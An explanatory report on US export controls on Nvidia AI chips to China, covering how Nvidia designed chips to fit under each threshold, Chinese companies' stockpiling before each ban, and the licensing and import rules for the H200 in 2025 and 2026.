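# China's stockpiling of Nvidia chips and its surplus of computing capacity

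## The chips, the US export rules, and training versus inference

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI), most of which the US company Nvidia designs. Chinese companies bought Nvidia chips in bulk before each new restriction took effect, and brokers brought in others that the rules banned. Yet by 2024 the press was reporting that new data centres across China stood largely idle, and commentators spoke of a surplus of chips. Other observers saw a shortage. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire argued that China lacked computing power and that the shortfall would grow each year. Both accounts can be true if the idle chips are of a different kind from those in short supply. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing what the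 hardware does and which properties the US rules restricted.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's AI chips are also called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from video game hardware. A chip's arithmetic speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. Its memory holds the numbers that make up the model, and its memory speed, or bandwidth, limits how fast those numbers reach the arithmetic units. Its connection speed limits how fast it can exchange results with other chips.

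Connection speed matters because large jobs need a cluster, which is many chips working on one task over a fast network. Clusters are usually built from servers with eight chips each. According to Nvidia's specifications, its H100 chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, the company's own link, compared with 128 gigabytes per second over the standard connection in ordinary servers.

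Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites the 2,788,000 chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. One chip would need 318 years to do that work. Two thousand chips would need about 58 days, provided that the network keeps them synchronized. They must exchange results repeatedly, so a slow link or a broken chip delays the rest. Chips spread in small lots across many buildings are therefore poorly suited to training a large model, however many there are in total.

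Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A single request occupies a few chips, often those of one server, for a few seconds, and separate servers can handle separate requests without exchanging data. Language models write their answers one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch a large share of the model from memory. According to McGuire, training requires both high processing performance and high memory bandwidth, while for inference bandwidth is often the more important of the two.

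An "inference chip" is a chip whose memory is fast relative to its arithmetic. It is better at running models than at training them, but it can still train them slowly. Any chip good enough for training can also run models.

### October 2022: a limit on performance and connection speed

In late August 2022, the US government sent Nvidia and its American rival AMD letters limiting their exports, according to a client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, followed with the general rule on 7 October, and the rule's limits on chips took effect two weeks later.

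The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two tests. Its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and its performance score had to be at least 4,800. The score is the chip's arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, which puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of the time, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 312 trillion 16-bit ones, and scores 4,992 either way. Its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, according to Nvidia's datasheet. The A100 therefore narrowly met both tests, while the newer H100, with a score of about 15,800, far exceeded both thresholds. The bureau would presume denial for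 most applicants, so the licence requirement worked as a ban.

The rules restricted only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure, and it chose the connection speed. The A800, its substitute for the A100, ran its link at 400 gigabytes per second, according to the hardware site Guru3D. The change took little time because Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses that let the company switch off defective parts after manufacture. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow the connection and left the processing power alone. The H800, the substitute for the H100, required minor re-engineering. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected neither chip. They had assumed that Chinese customers would fall back on the V100, a design from 2017, and that a new chip for the Chinese market would take years.

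The slower link was a drawback for buyers, but not enough to defeat the purpose of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and the industry analyst Ben Thompson notes that many of the company's engineering improvements are the kind made to work around limited connection speed. CSIS cites reporting by the news outlet The Information that there was effectively no market for large-scale smuggling while the 800 series was on legal sale. Former officials said that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not correct it until ten months later.

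### October 2023: performance and density

The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the connection test. Any data-centre chip needed a licence if its performance score, renamed total processing performance (TPP), was 4,800 or more. This threshold alone stopped the A800 and the H800, because Nvidia had not reduced their arithmetic performance.

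The bureau also foresaw an evasion. A buyer could order a larger number of smaller chips, each below 4,800, and combine them. It therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A small chip with a lot of arithmetic packed into it has a high density even if its total is modest. For data-centre chips the result was a two-tier scheme:

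- A licence is required at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- Advance notice to the government is required at a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or at 1,600 or more with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Officials then have 25 days to decide whether the exporter needs a licence after all.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. In a filing on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) said the new thresholds covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40 and L40S, and the RTX 4090, a card for video games. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official summary, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, exporters anywhere in the world now also needed a licence to supply controlled chips to a company headquartered in China, so Chinese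 companies could no longer legally buy them through foreign subsidiaries without a licence.

The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had applied it immediately to five of the company's data-centre chips, as Fortune (2023) reported. Companies had complained about the short notice given in 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had answered that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China "stockpile" components for future supercomputers.

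Nvidia's next substitute was the H20, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) describes as a cut-down H100. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, and has a density of 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The H20 falls 32 points below the second tier's TPP threshold of 2,400 and 0.3 below its density threshold of 3.2. It needed neither a licence nor a notice until April 2025, when the US government restricted it by means other than these thresholds.

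The H20's design is nearly the opposite of the A800's. In 2022 Nvidia left arithmetic speed unchanged in the A800 and slowed the connection between chips. The 2023 rule no longer counted connection speed, so the H20 has the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second but about 15 per cent of its arithmetic speed. Neither rule covered memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. The regulators had aimed at chips for training advanced models, and Nvidia stayed within their limits by designing an inference chip.

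### Comparing the chips

Analysts who add up different chips usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit arithmetic speed. An H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one H20 is about 0.15 H100e and 100,000 H20s are about 15,000 H100e.

The table lists the most capable common version of each main chip. The figures for the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300 come from Nvidia, and those for the H20 come from Tom's Hardware. The A800 and H800 rows repeat the figures for the A100 and H100, the chips they derive from, because Nvidia reduced the speed of the connection between chips, not their computing speed. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high as these by assuming that the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, which ordinary workloads seldom allow.

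| Chip | Released | 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Legal status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 624 | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 | Legal until August 2022; above the limits of both rules |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | Above the limits of both rules |
| A800 | 2022 | 624 | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 | Legal until October 2023 |
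| H800 | 2023 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2024 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | Legal without a licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 | Above the 2023 limits; US approval of sales announced December 2025 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 180 | 8.0 | Above the 2023 limits |
| B300 | 2025 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 288 | 8.0 | Above the 2023 limits |

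The H100e is a convenient but crude unit, and its largest omission is memory speed. An H20 has 0.15 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 but 1.19 times the memory speed, and for inference the second figure may be the more accurate comparison. An H200 counts as one H100 although its memory is 43 per cent faster and holds three-quarters more. Counting China's chips in H100e therefore understates what its H20s can do when they serve models, which matters when judging whether China has too many inference chips.

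H100e also doesn't account for connection speed, so the H800 scores the same as the H100. Nor does it account for the gap between advertised and achieved performance. McGuire notes that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, has about 80 per cent of the H100's processing performance on paper, while DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered 60 per cent. An unused chip in a warehouse also adds as much to a total in H100e as one in constant use.

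### Authorised sales, the grey market and smuggling

Chips reach Chinese users by several routes, and the terms for them overlap. In an authorised sale, Nvidia or one of its approved sellers supplies a declared buyer, with a US licence where one is required. The grey market is all trade outside Nvidia and its approved sellers. It includes both smuggled chips, which were brought into China in breach of US export controls, and chips that entered lawfully. For example, a company that bought A800s from an approved seller in early 2023 and resold them two years later was trading on the grey market but not smuggling.

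An H100 in a Chinese data centre in early 2025 was almost certainly smuggled. When CSIS published its study that year, the chip had never been legally available in China, and Chinese companies could not lawfully buy it through subsidiaries abroad either. An A100 may have arrived before or after August 2022, and it is impossible to tell which from the chip itself.

On paper, the Bureau of Industry and Security's first rule requires a US licence even to transfer a controlled chip within China. But according to press reports, Chinese law does not forbid buying or reselling such chips, so a dealer in Shenzhen can offer a smuggled server for sale without breaking Chinese law.

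## Official purchases before each ban, 2022 to April 2025

A company that expects to lose access to a chip has good reason to stockpile it, which means buying more than it currently needs. When buyers hear a rumour that Washington is preparing a new rule, they bring forward orders that they would otherwise have spread over a year or more. Nvidia cannot fill these orders at once, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC takes months to make its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July 2025 that restarting the supply chain for the H20 would take nine months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*. New rules often take effect immediately, and any chips that have not shipped by then stay outside China.

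Orders from such a rush are a poor guide to how many chips reached China. They can also overstate what buyers need, since those who expect Nvidia to ration its output may order extra in the hope of getting enough.

### A100s before October 2022

High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, made the best-known early purchase. According to ThePrint, it opened a 200-million-yuan cluster of 1,100 A100s in 2020 and finished a second one, with around 10,000 A100s, a year later for 1 billion yuan. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in *DeepSeek Debates*, dates the large purchase to 2021, before any export restrictions existed, so its timing does not fit stockpiling.

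High-Flyer also used the chips. To save money, its engineers chose the version of the A100 that plugs into a server's standard connection and designed the rest of the cluster around it, which suggests the chips weren't bought just to be stored. At an Nvidia conference in 2022, its researchers presented a method for getting more training work out of the cluster. According to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), computing power alone put the fund in a position to train its own ChatGPT earlier than the big companies. The fund had invested in AI early, and the export controls later made its chips hard to replace.

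There is little evidence of a wider rush in 2022, and buyers had little time for one. On 26 August, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence, "effective immediately", to export the A100 and the upcoming H100 to China, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). Converge Digest reported that Nvidia's sales forecast, published two days earlier, included about $400 million in potential Chinese sales that the requirement put at risk. Nvidia is unlikely to have included those sales if it expected the requirement, so most of its customers were probably surprised too.

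The interruption was short because Nvidia was selling the A800 by November, but Chinese buyers had seen how suddenly they could lose access to a chip.

### The A800 and H800 orders of 2023

By 2023 Chinese companies had another reason to buy, because many of them had set out at the same time to train competitors to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. In June 2023 JW Insights' *Chinese tech giant ByteDance places over $1 billion GPU orders with NVIDIA* relayed Chinese press reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips since January. That was close to Nvidia's total sales to businesses in China in 2022. The order covered about 100,000 A100s and H800s, including both delivered and pending chips.

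Two months later the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery in 2023, and a further $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024, according to the Reuters summary in Malay Mail (2023). *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* (Data Center Dynamics) adds that ByteDance accounted for nearly 70,000 A800s, worth about $700 million and due the following year, and already had 10,000 Nvidia chips. Both A800 orders work out at about $10,000 a chip. The two accounts of ByteDance's purchases differ in both chip type and number, so they should not be added together.

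According to Data Center Dynamics, the companies were stockpiling because they feared the Biden administration would also ban the A800. Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* reports Nvidia's explanation that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead. Nvidia had an interest in making the orders sound routine, but its explanation could be true. A Baidu employee told the Financial Times that the company could not train any large language model without the chips.

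Prices suggest that buyers were in a hurry. A strategic planner at a leading Chinese technology company said in August 2023 that it had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices for A100s, A800s, H100s and H800s on the open market, and had even bought scattered lots from small distributors. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* quotes the remark from the Chinese business press. For an A800 priced at $10,000, the premium for not having to wait would be $5,000 to $10,000. Such margins also attracted people who had no use for the chips. One technical expert described buyers from outside the industry who thought they could make money by hoarding chips and "stuffed them into a random data center". Their hardware is much more likely than Tencent's to have stood idle.

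The ban came in October 2023. DIGITIMES described Chinese companies racing to get the chips before the new rule took effect, but they had only about a week because the US government brought the date forward for Nvidia's main data-centre chips. The Financial Times reported that four companies had ordered $5 billion of chips, with $1 billion due for delivery in 2023 and the rest in 2024. The ban blocked the 2024 deliveries, except for any chips Nvidia had managed to ship early. The $5 billion in headlines about China's purchases is therefore the value of the chips ordered, not of those delivered.

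### H20s: requests, orders and deliveries

Nvidia's next legal chip for China, the H20, went on sale in the first half of 2024. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about one million H20s that year for around $12 billion, according to *Nvidia gets a boost from China’s DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025). The Chinese magazine Caijing estimated 700,000, and ChinaTalk notes that most Chinese industry insiders did not believe the higher number. Either figure is consistent with Nvidia's revenue in China, which was $17 billion from all products in the twelve months to 26 January 2025.

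The revenue rose steeply during the year. ChinaTalk puts it at $6.16 billion for the first half of 2024, which leaves about $11 billion for the second. Part of the increase must have come from the H20 reaching full production. But people in the industry already expected the chip to be banned, as the A800 had been. In September 2024 a Huawei representative told Caijing that H20s were on sale for now and that it was necessary to prepare for the worst.

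ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent prepared for a ban by asking Nvidia to ship around one million H20s as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May 2025, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. One of Nikkei's sources called this roughly a full year's supply, and another valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion. The Information reported that Chinese companies, including these three, had placed at least $16 billion of H20 orders in the first three months of 2025.

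Neither figure counts deliveries, for which the best source is Nvidia. The US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that the H20 now needed an export licence. Nvidia (2025) reported that, during that quarter, it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter. The table compares the figures. Its chip counts assume a price of $12,000 per chip, which is implied by Nikkei Asia's numbers.

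| Source | Value | Approximate chips | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia | Over $12 billion | 1,000,000 | Requests from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for early shipment |
| The Information | At least $16 billion | 1,330,000 | Orders from Chinese companies, January to March 2025 |
| Nvidia | $4.6 billion | 380,000 | Sales from 27 January to 9 April 2025 |
| Nvidia | $2.5 billion | 210,000 | Sales blocked in the rest of that quarter |
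| Nvidia | About $8 billion | 670,000 | Sales that Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter |

Nvidia's three figures add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion of orders. The match may be partly coincidence, because the $8 billion is a forecast and Nvidia's quarter began almost four weeks after the calendar year did. Still, the figures are consistent with Nvidia having delivered about 30% of what Chinese companies had ordered. Nikkei Asia's sources also said that several billion dollars' worth shipped before the curbs.

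The $12 billion and $16 billion figures are compatible because the first covers three companies and the second covers those three and others. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, equates the $16 billion with over 1.3 million chips, which implies nearly the same price per chip as Nikkei Asia's numbers. Adding the two figures would count the three companies twice, and neither figure is the size of China's stock.

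Even counting only delivered chips, Nvidia's H20 sales rose sharply, to $4.6 billion in about ten weeks. If it sold $12 billion of them over the whole of 2024, weekly sales had roughly doubled, and if those sales began only in April 2024, weekly sales had risen by almost half.

Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock that it could no longer sell and materials that it had promised to buy. It had first expected a charge of $5.5 billion but found other uses for some of the materials. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, tied the charge to orders from before 9 April and complained that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the inventory, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The charge reflects what the goods cost Nvidia, whereas the $2.5 billion and $8 billion in lost sales are what customers would have paid, so adding them would count the same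 chips twice. Huang's figure of $15 billion in forgone sales, which The Standard quotes, is close to the $15.1 billion total only by coincidence, because it leaves out the delivered chips and is well above the $10.5 billion in lost sales that Nvidia reported for the two quarters.

After Nvidia wrote the chips off, one supply-chain professor told Fortune (2025) that they would end up in a landfill, while another thought they were probably sitting in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The second was closer to the truth. In July, three months after the ban, Nvidia still had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in its inventory, according to The Standard's sources. That was about half as many as Chinese companies had ordered in early 2025. Kress had said that the chip had no market outside China, but Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold some elsewhere in the following quarter, for a benefit of $180 million, and recorded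 no H20 revenue from China.

### ByteDance's stock and its rivals' purchases

Two of Nikkei Asia's sources said ByteDance was among the most aggressive buyers. The size of its stockpile is less certain. Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* cites an April 2025 Caijing report that ByteDance had built up about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) of chips. According to the report, Tencent bought about 2 billion yuan of these chips in the first quarter, mostly H20s, to support AI products such as its chatbot Yuanbao, and Alibaba bought some for similar reasons. ByteDance called the report untrue.

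The 100 billion yuan cannot all be H20s that ByteDance had received. At $12,000 each, that would be more than 1.1 million chips, and would account for over 80 per cent of the $16.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia seems to have sold to all of China from the launch to the April 2025 cut-off. The sum is more plausible if it covers several years of purchases of various chips, and perhaps also orders that never arrived or hardware in ByteDance's foreign data centres. It is not far above the roughly 85 billion yuan that ByteDance spent on AI chips in 2025, according to a South China Morning Post report that de Sa-Mota (2026) summarises in *AI Daily*.

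If Caijing is right about the resale, ByteDance had some chips to spare, but not many. Tencent's purchase came to 2 per cent of the supposed stock, or about 23,000 H20s. ByteDance also offered less than a tenth of its computing power to outside customers and kept the rest for its own services. Tencent was one of the best-supplied companies in China, yet it was buying chips from a direct competitor while pressing Nvidia for more. This suggests that even the largest companies were short of chips, with ByteDance slightly better supplied than the others.

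### What the companies told investors

In November 2023, the month after the October ban, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company held one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China and had been the first to order H800s, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for ‘a Couple of Generations’* (2023). He said the stock would support Tencent's Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. Lau also warned that the curbs would eventually affect Tencent's cloud services and said the company would look for Chinese-made chips, as The Jakarta Post's *Tencent says has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but seeking to buy domestic* (2023) reported.

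Baidu was also calm. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said its reserve would let it keep improving its Ernie model for the next one or two years, according to Fan (2023), in *US chip export rules to have limited impact on Baidu*. Li added that Baidu could use alternative chips for inference, which needs less power­ful ones. Data Center Dynamics' *Impact of US GPU sanctions minimal, Baidu claims* shows that Li gave the same estimate a quarter later. If Baidu had been drawing down its reserve with no new supply, the estimate should have fallen by three months. Evidently, either the estimate was loose or Baidu was finding more chips. It had reportedly placed an order with Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu forecasts AI revenue growth and limited short-term impact*.

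Alibaba gave no such reassurance. It warned that the restrictions could damage its cloud unit's ability to offer products and perform existing contracts, and it abandoned a plan to spin the unit off (Fortune, 2023). Its statement differed partly because Tencent and Baidu were talking mainly about training their own models, a need they could plan for, while a cloud business has to supply whatever its customers order. Tencent had also warned about supplying its cloud customers.

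Their later behaviour fits this reading. Tencent had said it could train further generations of models, yet it bought more chips in the last quarter of 2024 to meet increased demand, according to Fortune (2025), and then joined the H20 rush. In May 2025, a month after the H20 ban, it told investors that it had "a pretty strong stockpile" and enough high-end chips to train models for a few more generations. It therefore expected its supply to last for at least as many generations as it had eighteen months earlier. By then it had bought more chips and concluded that smaller clusters could give very good training results.

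On the same call, Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, Lau said the chips would go first to advertising and content recommendation, because these earn money immediately, and then to training. The larger need was for inference, which Lau hoped to meet with more efficient software, smaller models and other suppliers' chips. Management gave low priority to renting out chips while supply was short. Caixin Global's *Tencent pushes forward on AI despite US chip curbs* (2025) likewise describes Tencent using its stockpile in its advertising and gaming businesses.

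Alibaba's warning also proved accurate. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2025 that the company was adding AI servers much more slowly than customers' orders were growing, according to The Low Down's *Alibaba Q2 FY2026 earnings call transcript*. None of these companies published a chip count, and a "generation" of models has no fixed length, so investors could learn from the statements that training would continue but not how large the stocks were.

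### Fear of a ban and demand for AI

The rush to buy H20s coincided with a boom in demand for DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and companies across China hurried to offer it to their users. Nolan cites Reuters sources who said in February that H20 orders had surged mainly because of DeepSeek, not fear of new rules. Smaller companies in healthcare and education were buying servers to run DeepSeek's models, and they seem unlikely to have been hedging against new US Commerce Department rules. In February, Tencent also began building DeepSeek into WeChat, its messaging and payments app, which greatly increased its need for computing power, according to Nikkei Asia.

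Nikkei Asia's other evidence suggests that fear of a cut-off drove the purchases. The three big buyers had begun preparing for one in 2024, before R1 existed, and they wanted a year's supply within about five months. A Chinese technology executive told the newspaper that every major company had been stockpiling H20s because a ban was widely expected. Another executive, at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba, said the customers were "very calm" after the April restriction and still intended to build more data centres that year.

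The two sets of sources were describing different moments. Reuters' sources spoke in February, while The Information's total runs to the end of March and Nikkei Asia's executives were looking back after the ban. Demand better explains why the companies wanted H20s, and fear explains why they wanted them by May. What they did with the chips that arrived also suggests that they weren't buying more than they needed. Tencent installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, according to IFP, and later rationed its chips among its own businesses. A company with a large surplus would have been keen to rent it out. The chips that Nvidia never delivered can't be checked in this way, and the full million might have been more than the companies needed.

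The 2023 round looks more mixed. The large companies wanted chips for training and used them, but many smaller ones had given up building their own models by 2024, and speculators had bought hardware they could not run. According to ChinaTalk, reports of idle computing centres date from early 2024, before Nvidia had shipped H20s in quantity and a year before the H20 rush. The Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had hoarded by then were mostly A100s, A800s and H800s, all suited to training.

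## Legal access since April 2025: US licences, Chinese limits and rental abroad

Until April 2025, Chinese companies could buy the H20, the best chip Nvidia could legally sell them, without permission from either government. The US then began requiring an export licence, which ended the rush for H20s. Within months, buyers also needed China's permission to import the chip. For most of the time since, at least one of the two governments has been unwilling to approve sales.

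### The H20: Washington relents and Beijing objects

The H20 fell below the thresholds of the 2023 rule, so the US government restricted it by writing to Nvidia directly. According to a company filing, the restriction covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, connection speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

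The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences, and it ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling the chip to China in return for the licences. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not put this arrangement into a regulation.

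By then Beijing was also raising objections. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied this. In August Bloomberg reported that officials were advising companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China and could sell there without a US licence.

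Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s between August and October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. At $12,000 a chip, that is about 4,000 chips, compared with some 380,000 in the ten weeks before the April ban. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Kress says that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Competition can explain only a small part of the fall, because three of the largest buyers had asked for a million H20s that spring and Chinese chipmakers could not have replaced that many chips in half a year. The official warnings are the more likely cause, perhaps together with a hope that Washington would soon allow a better chip.

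### The H200 rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) traces the change in licensing policy to that announcement. The administration argued that such sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

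The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets the legal terms. Exporters still need a licence for the H200, but the bureau now judges each application on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse, provided that the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,000 and a memory speed of 8,000. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to fit just under the limits, as it did with the A800 and the H20.

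The exporter has to certify several further things:

- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product as US customers have received for use in the United States, counted from its launch to the date of the application.
- The exports will not delay any order from a US customer or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make comparable or better chips for US users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test each shipment there before it leaves. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch.
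- The buyer will keep military users away from the chips, including users who connect remotely, and will supply a list of any remote customers in China, Russia and six other places.

The first of these is a generous cap for a chip that has been on the market since 2024. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China, and each further US sale would raise the allowance. The cap limits China's share of each product but sets no fixed ceiling on its total computing power.

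The rule also limits where the chips can go. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the easier review covers only exports from the United States. The bureau still presumes denial for chips shipped from another country, passed on within China by a Chinese owner, or meant for a Chinese company's data centre abroad. ByteDance can therefore apply for H200s to use in Beijing but has little hope of a licence for the same chips in Malaysia.

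The rule does not include the 25 per cent payment to the United States that Trump had announced in a social media post, quoted in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The government instead collects the money through a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It can do this because the chips must be tested in a US laboratory. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips would otherwise have no reason to pass through the United States. The government probably taxes the chips on entry because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

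### Beijing's limits and their motives

On the day the bureau issued the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) quoted David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. That remained true for the next six months. By May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Kress said that month that Nvidia had earned nothing from it in China and that she did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

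Beijing eased its limits slightly in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to a report by The Information, summarised by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The government had not settled on a total, but the number might be under 200,000, while a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell chips.

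The same account gives two reasons for the earlier refusals. Chinese officials feared that large numbers of American chips would hold back the domestic chip industry, and they said that foreign chips could be a cybersecurity risk. Protecting the industry seems to have mattered more. Beijing admitted a limited number of chips, and *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. This is roughly what a government protecting its own chipmakers would do. If Beijing had been convinced that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors, it would probably not have let China's leading AI companies train their best models on them.

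Analysts told Feng that Beijing intended the July approvals to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" and give domestic chipmakers time to develop better products. A Shanghai export-control lawyer said Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. The approvals were for training, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. Inference is the easier market for Chinese chipmakers to enter. Beijing was in effect reserving it for them and importing chips for training, a market they could not yet supply.

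Bloomberg describes Chinese laboratories as struggling to find enough computing power to train and run models, so officials did not necessarily think China had inference chips to spare.

Domestic chipmakers' share of the market depends on which chips are counted. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged ten months later that homemade chips had cornered the market. Both statements make sense for new, lawful sales of powerful chips, because Nvidia had almost no such chips that both governments would accept. But they do not describe the chips in use, which include those that Nvidia sold in China before April 2025, or what customers wanted. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered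 more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. As in 2025, orders may greatly exceed deliveries, but they show that the three companies still wanted Nvidia chips.

### One order from Taiwan to the mainland

Nvidia had to apply to the US Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence to sell H200s to ByteDance. The application had to describe the physical security of ByteDance's data centre and how ByteDance screens its own customers, and list any Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely. The US government cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report, published in Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

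The chips then had to travel from Taiwan to the United States, where Nvidia paid the tariff and a laboratory confirmed that their speed and memory matched the application. From there they could go to Hong Kong. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so sending chips there already requires US permission. But Hong Kong has its own customs system, so the chips need a second permission, from Beijing, to enter the mainland.

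By mid-August 2026 ByteDance had received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, a tenth of its US allowance. Chinese regulators told companies they could ship processors to Hong Kong, but wanted the hardware kept off the mainland so that domestic chipmakers could grow. The January rule presumes denial of licences for Chinese-owned data centres in other countries, so Hong Kong and Macau are the only places where ByteDance could use most of its allowance and satisfy both governments.

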